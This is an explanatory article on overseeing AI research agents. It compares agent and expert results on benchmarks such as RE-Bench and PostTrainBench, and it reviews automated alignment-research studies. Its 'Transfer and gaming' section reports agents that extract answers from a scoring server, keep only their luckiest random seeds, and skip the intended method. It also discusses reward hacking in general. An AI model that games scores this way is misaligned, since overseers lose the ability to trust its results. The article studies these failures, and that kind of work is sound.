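# Overseeing AI systems that are superhuman at ML engineering but weak at research judgment

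## Engineering, research judgment and oversight

A research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, writes and runs code, and reports results, over many steps and with little human input. Such agents could work in many sciences, but the ones that matter most to AI developers do machine learning research, which involves preparing data, training and testing models, and writing up the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an intermediate stage, the "research intern", as a system that follows people's instructions on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

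Machine learning research requires both engineering and research judgment, and an AI agent can be good at one without being good at the other. ML engineering is building, running and debugging the code, data and training runs of machine learning. Engineering mistakes tend to be easy to notice, because the program crashes or the trained model does badly on a test. Research judgment is deciding which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, what the evidence supports, and when to stop or change course. A mistake of judgment can go unnoticed for months, even when every program in the project runs correctly. If an agent is excellent at engineering but poor at judgment, it is hard to supervise because it is weakest at the work that is hardest to check.

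### How a research agent works

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a training run by itself, but its text can include requests for such actions. The scaffold carries out these requests in a loop. It gives the model the instructions and the record so far, executes any tool request in the reply, adds the result to the record, and repeats. It also handles permissions and shortens the record when it grows too long. Many authors call the scaffold a "harness", and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent.

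The tools usually fall into four groups: reading and writing files, running commands on the operating system, searching files and the web, and keeping track of a long session. Agents also have a compute budget. In PostTrainBench, each agent has ten hours on one H100, a processor (GPU) that AI companies use for training. The agent must train a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, to do better on one chosen test.

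In one run that Rank and colleagues print, the agent checked its remaining time and measured the untrained model. It looked for training data on the web and wrote a training program that filtered out examples resembling the test questions. The first training run timed out after more than five hours with well under half the work done, so the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. It then tracked down a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for a somewhat larger run. The whole task took 104 turns and $4.62 in model fees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed a far larger budget in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*: six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs. They also let the agent hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further copies of the model working under it. They ran a shadow evaluation, in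 which an agent receives the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade its answer.

Because the scaffold does so much, claims about what "the model" can do are nearly always about the model and scaffold together. Starace (2026) makes this criticism of published scores in general in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The problem is greater for research, because a scaffold can contain a person's judgment. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes open instructions, which test whether the agent can discover a method, from detailed pipelines with worked examples, which test whether it can execute and adapt one.

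### Six phases of research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O∗NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations whose task descriptions are far too broad to show which parts of an AI researcher's job AI has taken over. Without a finer list, forecasters risk what the proposal calls streetlighting, or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. The proposal rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. These ratings are the authors' impressions, and the proposal describes the whole list as a first attempt.

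OpenAI's short labels for the six categories are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A hypothetical project can illustrate all six. Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot confidently gives wrong answers, and a small team wonders whether training it on examples of answers that admit ignorance would help.

| Phase | The project | What a program can check | What someone must judge |
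|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | The team picks this question over making the chatbot faster, and allots two weeks and 500 GPU-hours. | Whether the plan fits the budget | Whether the question matters more than its rivals |
| Design | One copy of the chatbot will train on 5,000 examples of admitted ignorance, another on 5,000 ordinary ones. Success means a third fewer confident wrong answers than the ordinary copy gives, at a cost of at most two percentage points of right answers. | Whether the plan names a measure and a threshold | Whether the comparison is fair and the threshold sensible |
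| Build | An agent writes the code and collects the examples. | Whether the code passes its tests, and whether any example repeats a test question | Whether the examples resemble what customers ask |
| Run | The agent trains both copies and restarts a job that crashed. | Whether the jobs finish and the machines stay healthy | Whether an odd dip halfway through is a reason to stop |
| Analyse | Confident wrong answers are 40% fewer; right answers are down by one point. | The arithmetic, and whether the result clears the threshold | Whether the chatbot learned what it does not know, or only a cautious tone |
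| Communicate | The agent drafts a report that recommends the change. | Whether the figures match the logs | Whether the conclusion outruns the experiment |

Building and running offer the most to check, and deciding offers the least. This may be one reason why people at OpenAI still set the priorities and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents there write. But no phase is purely one or the other. The analysis row is the most worrying. A program would pass the result because it clears the threshold. Someone who reads fifty of the answers might notice that the chatbot now puts "I may be wrong, but" in front of nearly everything, right or wrong, and that the scoring program counted only flat assertions as confident.

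*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp from fuzzy tasks in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. "Checkable" and "judged" are plainer words for much the same contrast. Fuzzy work is not always hard to supervise. Everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous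 aether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence, and consulting more physicists would not have helped.

### Four parts of research judgment

Research taste is the part of research judgment used to choose problems and experiments before any results are known.

Choosing problems means deciding what deserves effort. A team could spend a month raising a model's score from 96 to 97 on a test that every rival already passes, or finding out why the model fails when customers mix two languages. Both projects are feasible, but only the second is likely to teach anyone much. Agents often make progress by hill-climbing, which means trying small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that hill-climbing can't produce a set of candidate hypotheses, because there is no score to raise until someone has chosen the question.

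Choosing experiments comes next. In the chatbot project, a twenty-minute trial on 200 examples might show whether the full run is worth its 500 GPU-hours. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a small experiment like this is useful only if its result is uncertain beforehand and the researcher can forecast that result well enough to base a decision on the forecast. Information theory quantifies the first condition. A yes-or-no experiment that succeeds with probability *p* yields on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information, which is one bit at even odds and about 0.08 bits when success is 99% certain. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer matters (a coin toss also yields one bit), so that remains a question of taste.

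The researcher then has to weigh the results. Suppose five experiments all suggest that a safety measure works, and each has a one-in-five chance of misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, but if the risk comes entirely from a set of test questions they share, it is still about one in five. Bowkis and colleagues regard combining correlated evidence as one of the hardest tasks to supervise, because the researcher can be far too confident in the overall conclusion even when each experiment is sound within its stated uncertainty. Weighing evidence also means recognizing when an approach has failed and it is best to start again.

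The last part is caution about cost and harm, which an agent needs because rules can cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. An agent short of training data might find an access key to a paid service in a shared folder. Using the key would improve the result, and the agent's instructions don't mention it. A careful researcher would ask whose key it is. The same caution applies to spending most of a shared budget on a hunch, or deleting old files to make room for new ones.

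### Scores and forecasts

In a fixed-score task, a program grades the result on a measure that someone chose in advance. PostTrainBench consists of such tasks, as do most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare models. These tasks still depend on judgment, but mainly at the start, when someone decides which measure is worth improving. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the scores can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A high score may not carry over to messier work, because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained for. A low score may reflect only that the agent ran into a login puzzle or a limit on how often it could call a website.

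A held-out test is an evaluation on data or tasks that the agent could not see or tune against. One reason to use one is that the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Suppose an agent tries fifty versions of the chatbot on the same 300 questions and reports the best score. If all fifty have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. The best of the fifty scores will then be about six points too high on average, while the same version will average 70% on fresh questions.

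Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The crudest form is training on the test questions, and another is submitting a model that someone else had already trained. The rules of PostTrainBench forbid both. A held-out test exposes an agent that memorised the answers, but it would not expose the chatbot's new habit of hedging, which raises the score on unseen questions just as much.

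Pre-registration is writing down the hypothesis, the test and the threshold for success before an experiment runs, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often one is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the experiments to which it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 40% of experiments succeed and an agent says "40%" about every one of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between experiments.

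### What "superhuman" can mean

An agent may be faster than a person, cheaper, or better than a named human baseline on a named task. These are separate claims, and calling an agent superhuman at engineering makes none of them. A claim that an agent is better needs to specify who it was compared with, the hours and tools allowed, and how many attempts the best result was chosen from. *ResearchGym* (2026) argues that comparisons between scaffolds are meaningful only under identical conditions, such as the same web access, budgets and prompts. The same applies to comparisons between agents and people.

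Even a named baseline needs careful interpretation. PostTrainBench compares the models that agents train with the official versions that the developers released. Expert teams made the official versions with far more computing power, but they wanted a model that does many things well, while the agent trains for one test. An agent that wins has shown that it can beat the official model on that test, but not that it is better than the experts at making a broadly capable model.

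AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI, and it can be much smaller than the speed-up of any one task. For example, coding might take 40% of a project's time, with the rest spent waiting for computers and for people to make decisions. If an agent does the coding ten times faster, the project still needs 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which makes it about 1.6 times faster overall.

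### Why oversight is hard

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Faster agents widen this gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions per day. For example, one person might be in charge of ten agents, each making a dozen choices a day that could change a conclusion, such as which data to drop, which comparison to run or when to give up. Reviewing all 120 choices at ten minutes each would take twenty hours, while looking up the ten final scores would take a minute.

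Agents also make some supervision easier. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave detailed logs, that they can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept, and that researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review. It is unclear whether companies will use the time that way. An AI reviewer, a model that criticises or scores research, could read all 120 choices, but assessing them requires research judgment, which is the ability in doubt.

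The remaining errors will also be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because developers train models partly on human approval. This training discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes may be ones that no human colleague would make. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", a name that the model being tested can read. A reviewer used to checking human work might never think to look at the file name. Chan and colleagues warn that as people hand over more of the coding, they may also lose the detailed knowledge of the systems that lets them spot errors at all.

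## Benchmarks that score agents by a fixed number

Most of the evidence that AI agents are good at ML engineering comes from tasks scored by a fixed number. RE-Bench is the most useful place to start, because human experts did the same tasks as the agents under the same conditions.

### One task from start to finish

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents seven hand-made research engineering tasks. Most of the researchers worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each participant, human or AI, receives a working starting solution with much room for improvement, a machine with one to six H100 processors, and a way to score progress.

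In the task called Optimize LLM Foundry, the starting solution is a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing language model further on new examples. The participant must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. According to METR, the original script takes 272 seconds to work through 1,000 examples, and the official solution takes 94. The raw score is the natural logarithm of the running time, which is 5.6 for the original and 4.54 for the official solution. To compare results across tasks, evaluators rescale the scores so that the starting solution counts as 0 and the official one as 1. For a script that takes *t* seconds, this gives

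score = (ln 272 − ln *t*) / (ln 272 − ln 94).

Each halving of the running time therefore adds about 0.65 to the score. Going from 272 seconds to 136 raises the score as much as going from 94 to 47, although the second step saves far fewer seconds and is probably much harder.

A sensible participant would time each part of the script, change whatever wastes the most time, run the script again and keep the change if the score improves. The human experts had eight hours for this. The score measures nearly everything that matters in the task except the requirement that the script behave the same way, which the fastest possible script would violate by skipping the training altogether.

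The other tasks are similar. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* describes them as optimization or prediction problems in which the participant tries to make a number go up. Several have a twist so that nobody can succeed by repeating a standard tutorial. For example, one task is to build a masked language model, which fills in missing words, without division or exponentiation.

### Experts and agents on RE-Bench

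In 2024 Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at benchmark tasks. The tasks were feasible but hard, with 82% of the attempts scoring above zero and 24% matching or beating the official solution. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of that year. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

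The 32 hours were a total over several attempts. For humans, this meant taking the best result from four experts who worked eight hours each. The agents could divide the same total into many shorter attempts, and they needed to, because most of their solutions scored close to zero. Yet both models wrote a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on the GPU, than any of the nine experts who tried that task. Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, so they could do well despite a poor average, as long as the score identified the rare success.

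Google DeepMind now runs part of RE-Bench on its own models. The evaluation in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) omits two tasks that need internet access and allows 16 two-hour attempts on the other five. For most tasks, only the best attempt counts. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives an average score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model cut the running time of the LLM Foundry script to 47 seconds, which the company describes as double the human score. The script is twice as fast as the human solution, but it scores about 1.65 on METR's logarithmic scale.

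An average of 1.27 beats the official solution, which about a quarter of the experts matched in eight hours. Whether it beats the best of four experts working eight hours each, also 32 hours in total, is less clear. If each expert had a 24% chance of matching the official solution, at least one of the four would match it 1 − 0.76⁴ = 67% of the time, and some would score well above it.

Single attempts are a better guide to reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates calculated from METR's logs: 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was in use by March 2026. The lab doesn't state what score counts as a pass, so the rates are useful for comparing models with each other but not with people. With Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%, RE-Bench probably has little room left to measure stronger models.

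Even so, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for automating machine learning research. That capability means doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind regards RE-Bench as a narrow subset of that work. A model that scores low on it is therefore very unlikely to have the full capability, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model has it.

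### Post-training, speedruns and competitions

On PostTrainBench, agents still trail people overall. Rank and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' official models. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for newer agents on one small base model, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July, reached 36.5%. The official model scored 44.8% and the base model 4.5%, so the agent achieved about four-fifths of the official improvement. The official scores also differ between the two papers, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

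The individual tests are more informative. The last column below takes the best result from five general-purpose agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 84.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
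| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 29.6 | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.1 | 56.1 | 58.9 |

Agents win on two tests and tie on a third, but the last column overstates how well any one agent would do, because it shows the best agent's score on each test, chosen after the results were known. The agent running on Kimi K3 had the best result on four of the seven tests but scored zero on function calling, the same as the untrained model. A company that delegated this work to one agent could not count on getting the scores in the last column.

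Some of the progress on PostTrainBench also comes from people, who design the scaffolds that agents run in. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several scaffolds that raise scores by adding structure. One keeps a tree of different attempts at preparing data, and another sets out planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as explicit steps. In such cases, some of the judgment comes from the scaffold. RSI-Dojo itself generates many similar tasks for training models, which may build a real skill but also makes the benchmark less novel to those models.

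The NanoGPT speedrun is a community contest to train a small language model, roughly at GPT-2's level, to a set quality as fast as possible. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce each successive human record. Agents running on R1 and o3-mini fell short of the human speed-ups even when given a description of the exact code changes. By August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had listed the speedrun among the tasks on which agents had beaten expert performance, alongside a scored alignment problem in which weaker models train stronger ones. For the speedrun, the company Prime Intellect had used the agents in a large-scale search over training configurations. The agents did beat the human baseline, but a human contestant would hardly have had as many trials.

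MLE-bench and PaperBench are weaker guides to whether today's agents beat people at research. MLE-bench enters agents in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with a 24-hour time limit, and ranks them against the human entrants. *ResearchGym* lists it among the benchmarks whose answers may have been in models' training data, so a high rank could partly reflect memorization. PaperBench requires agents to reproduce published papers within 12 hours, at a cost of about $466. Memorization is less of a concern there, but the published paper already gives agents the research question and a method that works.

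### Poor results, and whether they still hold

Three benchmarks that come closer to whole experiments gave far worse results, all with older models.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 published AI papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and must design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. Agents often got 20% to 35% of the individual design or implementation elements right. But the best agent, running on o3-mini, got everything right in only 0.5% of the tasks checked, and one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.4%. Many of the failures were engineering errors. The code lacked essential components in 39.7% of cases, and the software environment was badly configured in 29.4%. Agents misclassified the experiment's variables less often, in 16.1% of cases.

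*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on seven competitions from machine learning conferences, where good results are supposed to require a new method. A score of 0 matches the baseline solution, and 100 matches the top human entry. Each agent had eight trials, of up to five hours each on most tasks, and only its best one counted. The best agent, running on gemini-exp-1206, still averaged only 9.3, and two-thirds of that average came from one task, rainfall prediction.

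Zhang and colleagues also tried giving agents good ideas. An agent running on GPT-4o averaged 5.4 with its own ideas, 3.5 with ideas from published papers and top entrants, and 7.1 with ideas from another AI model. If a lack of ideas had been the main obstacle, the human ideas should have helped a great deal. The agent apparently couldn't turn them into working methods, so the low scores are poor evidence about research judgment.

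ResearchGym is built from five papers that won recognition at 2025 conferences. It keeps each paper's data, grading code and baseline methods but removes the paper's new method. The agent has to find its own, usually within 12 to 24 hours on one GPU. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each paper three times. It improved on the baselines in 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Yet that one successful run, on a method for explaining predictions from time series, beat the paper's own solution. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also occasionally did very well but were generally unreliable.

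The EXP-Bench and MLRC-Bench results are probably out of date, although this is inferred from other benchmarks, not from new runs. The models tested date from late 2024 and early 2025. In Stanford AIMS Lab's figures, GPT-4o passed none of its RE-Bench attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% about a year later. An agent at that level is unlikely to omit essential code from four in ten experiments.

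The models tested in ResearchGym were already competent engineers. Better ones have appeared since, so the figure of 1 in 15 is probably out of date too, but the weaknesses behind it may remain. ResearchGym lists impatience, poor management of time and resources, and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. When Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on open research questions in 2026, the agents completed all the engineering without help, but finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and with papers that did not meet their own standard.

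### What a fixed score leaves out

A fixed-score task needs little research judgment from the agent because the people who made the task have already exercised most of it. ResearchGym started with 1,387 papers. Automatic filters cut these to 90, and people then chose five whose problems had an objective measure of success, room for invention and experiments that would finish in time. A researcher who picks a new problem has to judge whether it is worth solving, whether a solution exists and whether the available computer is powerful enough, but the selection process had already settled these questions for the five problems given to agents.

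The score also defines what counts as success. A script that runs in 47 seconds is better than one that takes 94, if both do the same job. In the chatbot project from the previous section, someone had to decide whether fewer confident mistakes meant that the chatbot knew more or only hedged more. A benchmark maker answers that kind of question once, when choosing the measure. If the maker chooses the wrong measure, a better agent will score higher, but its result will still be wrong.

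Finally, failed attempts matter little on these benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of its single attempts in the Stanford figures, while its average in Google's test, mostly from the best of 16 attempts, was above the official solution. These results are compatible, because an agent with a 35% chance on each of 16 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.65¹⁶, or 99.9%, chance of succeeding at least once. (The real figure would be lower, because a model may be very bad at one task and excellent at another.) The scoring program finds the success, and the other 15 attempts don't affect the score. But if an agent writes 16 papers on an open question, no program can pick out the sound one. Somebody has to read them, and rejecting a persuasive bad paper may take longer than accepting a good one.

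In RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment, participants use small training runs to predict what will work in a larger one, without seeing their score. Google's evaluators average all attempts on this task because an agent can't use scores to choose its best one. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high on it as the Gemini 2.5 models, so agents seem to be improving at some kinds of prediction without feedback. High scores on the other tasks show that agents can do well there without much judgment, but not that they lack it.

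### Judgment inside a scored task

Agents still need judgment when they can see their score, especially about how to use their time. An agent has to decide whether to refine a method that works, start a longer experiment that may not finish, or abandon the approach. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent's performance stopped improving after about nine hours, although some tasks allowed 24. The PostTrainBench agent described earlier lost more than half of its ten hours to a training run that timed out. The code was correct, but the agent had started a job too big for the time available.

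More recent agents do make use of longer periods. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models through 134 tasks for 12 hours each, with 39 of the tasks in science and machine learning. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time spent, *C* is the ceiling that the agent approaches, *h* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *b* controls how sharply the score rises. Suppose *h* is three hours and *b* is 1. The agent then reaches half of its ceiling after three hours, 80% after 12 and 89% after 24. The second twelve hours bring much less than the first.

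The curve is little help to an agent in the middle of a task, because it describes an average, while single runs include long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional reversals. After four hours without progress, an agent must guess whether it is near a breakthrough or at a dead end. *EdgeBench* also found that one continuous run did better than several independent restarts, presumably because the agent could learn from its failures. The 2024 comparison on RE-Bench, where agents did best by making many short attempts, now looks dated. But *EdgeBench* doesn't show that agents now use a long day better than people do, because no human experts worked under the same limits.

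An agent's score depends on the size of its budget as well as how it uses it. joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators often give AI systems too little labor to show what they can do. This is a fair objection to reading any low score as a fixed limit, but it applies less well to an agent that stops early with money left.

An agent must also decide how far to trust the score it can see. Zhang and colleagues let agents try out their methods on development data but graded the final versions on a held-out test. Some tasks also have conflicting aims. In the machine unlearning competition, a model has to forget certain data while keeping everything else it has learned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated these as separate goals and scored −94.7, far below the baseline it started from.

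People or programs can easily check many new ideas in mathematics and computing. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, uses a language model to propose algorithms and a program to evaluate each one. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. A proof doesn't need a score, since it either holds or has a gap that a reader can point to. In both cases, an AI system can propose many bad ideas without misleading anyone for long. By contrast, a new idea in machine learning often has no comparable test until someone has run the experiment and decided what its result means.

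## Experiments in which agents do alignment research

Alignment researchers have many more ideas than time to test them, so agents that run experiments quickly could help them a great deal. But much of alignment research has no score for an agent to improve. Two studies from Anthropic avoided this difficulty by choosing alignment problems with a score. In both, agents outscored human researchers, though under conditions that favored the agents.

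### A weak teacher and a strong student

Training on human approval will work less well if AI systems come to know more than the people judging their answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studies a version of this problem that researchers can test now. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger one stands in for the superhuman AI. Ideally, training on the small model's flawed labels brings out abilities that the larger model already has, but the larger model may instead learn to copy the mistakes in those labels.

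*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers first train the weak model on correct answers. They then have it label new examples, and train the strong model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done with a perfect teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

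PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model that learned from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy that learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 65% of the time has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.25. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

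The formula requires correct answers, both to measure accuracy and to train the ceiling model. Researchers have these answers because the experiments use questions that people can already answer, but they would not have them for questions that only a superhuman system could answer.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents did not have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. They worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. Each agent began from a deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training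 data or using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings), and decided everything else itself.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

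Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped them internally. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the directions that succeeded to fail, so their research taste was unreliable on this problem.

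The human baseline is weak evidence that agents are better researchers. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the authors' baseline code. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. Nobody tested what a human team could invent with 800 hours and unlimited access to the scoring server. The cost figures are more persuasive, because few laboratories could hire a team of researchers for 800 hours at $22 an hour.

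The vague starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance hurt performance in early trials. Agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, and worse still when they had to work from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed when the agents tested them. Agents that planned their own work tended to try a small experiment before committing to a full training run, which is a sign of some research judgment.

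### Transfer and gaming

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set effectively became a validation set (data used to choose between methods), because the agents could submit as often as they liked. As a better test, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

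The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. Performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the researchers may not have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial poorly. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

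The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher.
- On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that make each training run slightly different, and kept the luckiest result.
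- Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its answer to one question and resubmit. If the score rose, the new answer was right.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks before the experiment. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on somewhat different questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts, because those questions shared some of the patterns that agents exploited in the mathematics and code data. The main experiment therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game.

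### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from one problem to ten. For each type of bad behavior, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | Behavior the agents had to reduce | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
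| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
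| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. They began with four other agents' survey of published methods. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent could not revise the paper after seeing the result. This is partial pre-registration, since it fixes the method in advance but sets no threshold for success. Before each run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behavior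 of a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluators calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%, so agents gained nothing by neglecting a benchmark. The evaluators also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

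Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods nearly always did better than no training when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge model rates the responses. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

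### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods under the same rules. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

But the researchers could not run their ideas even once, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result would probably have changed something and tried again. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

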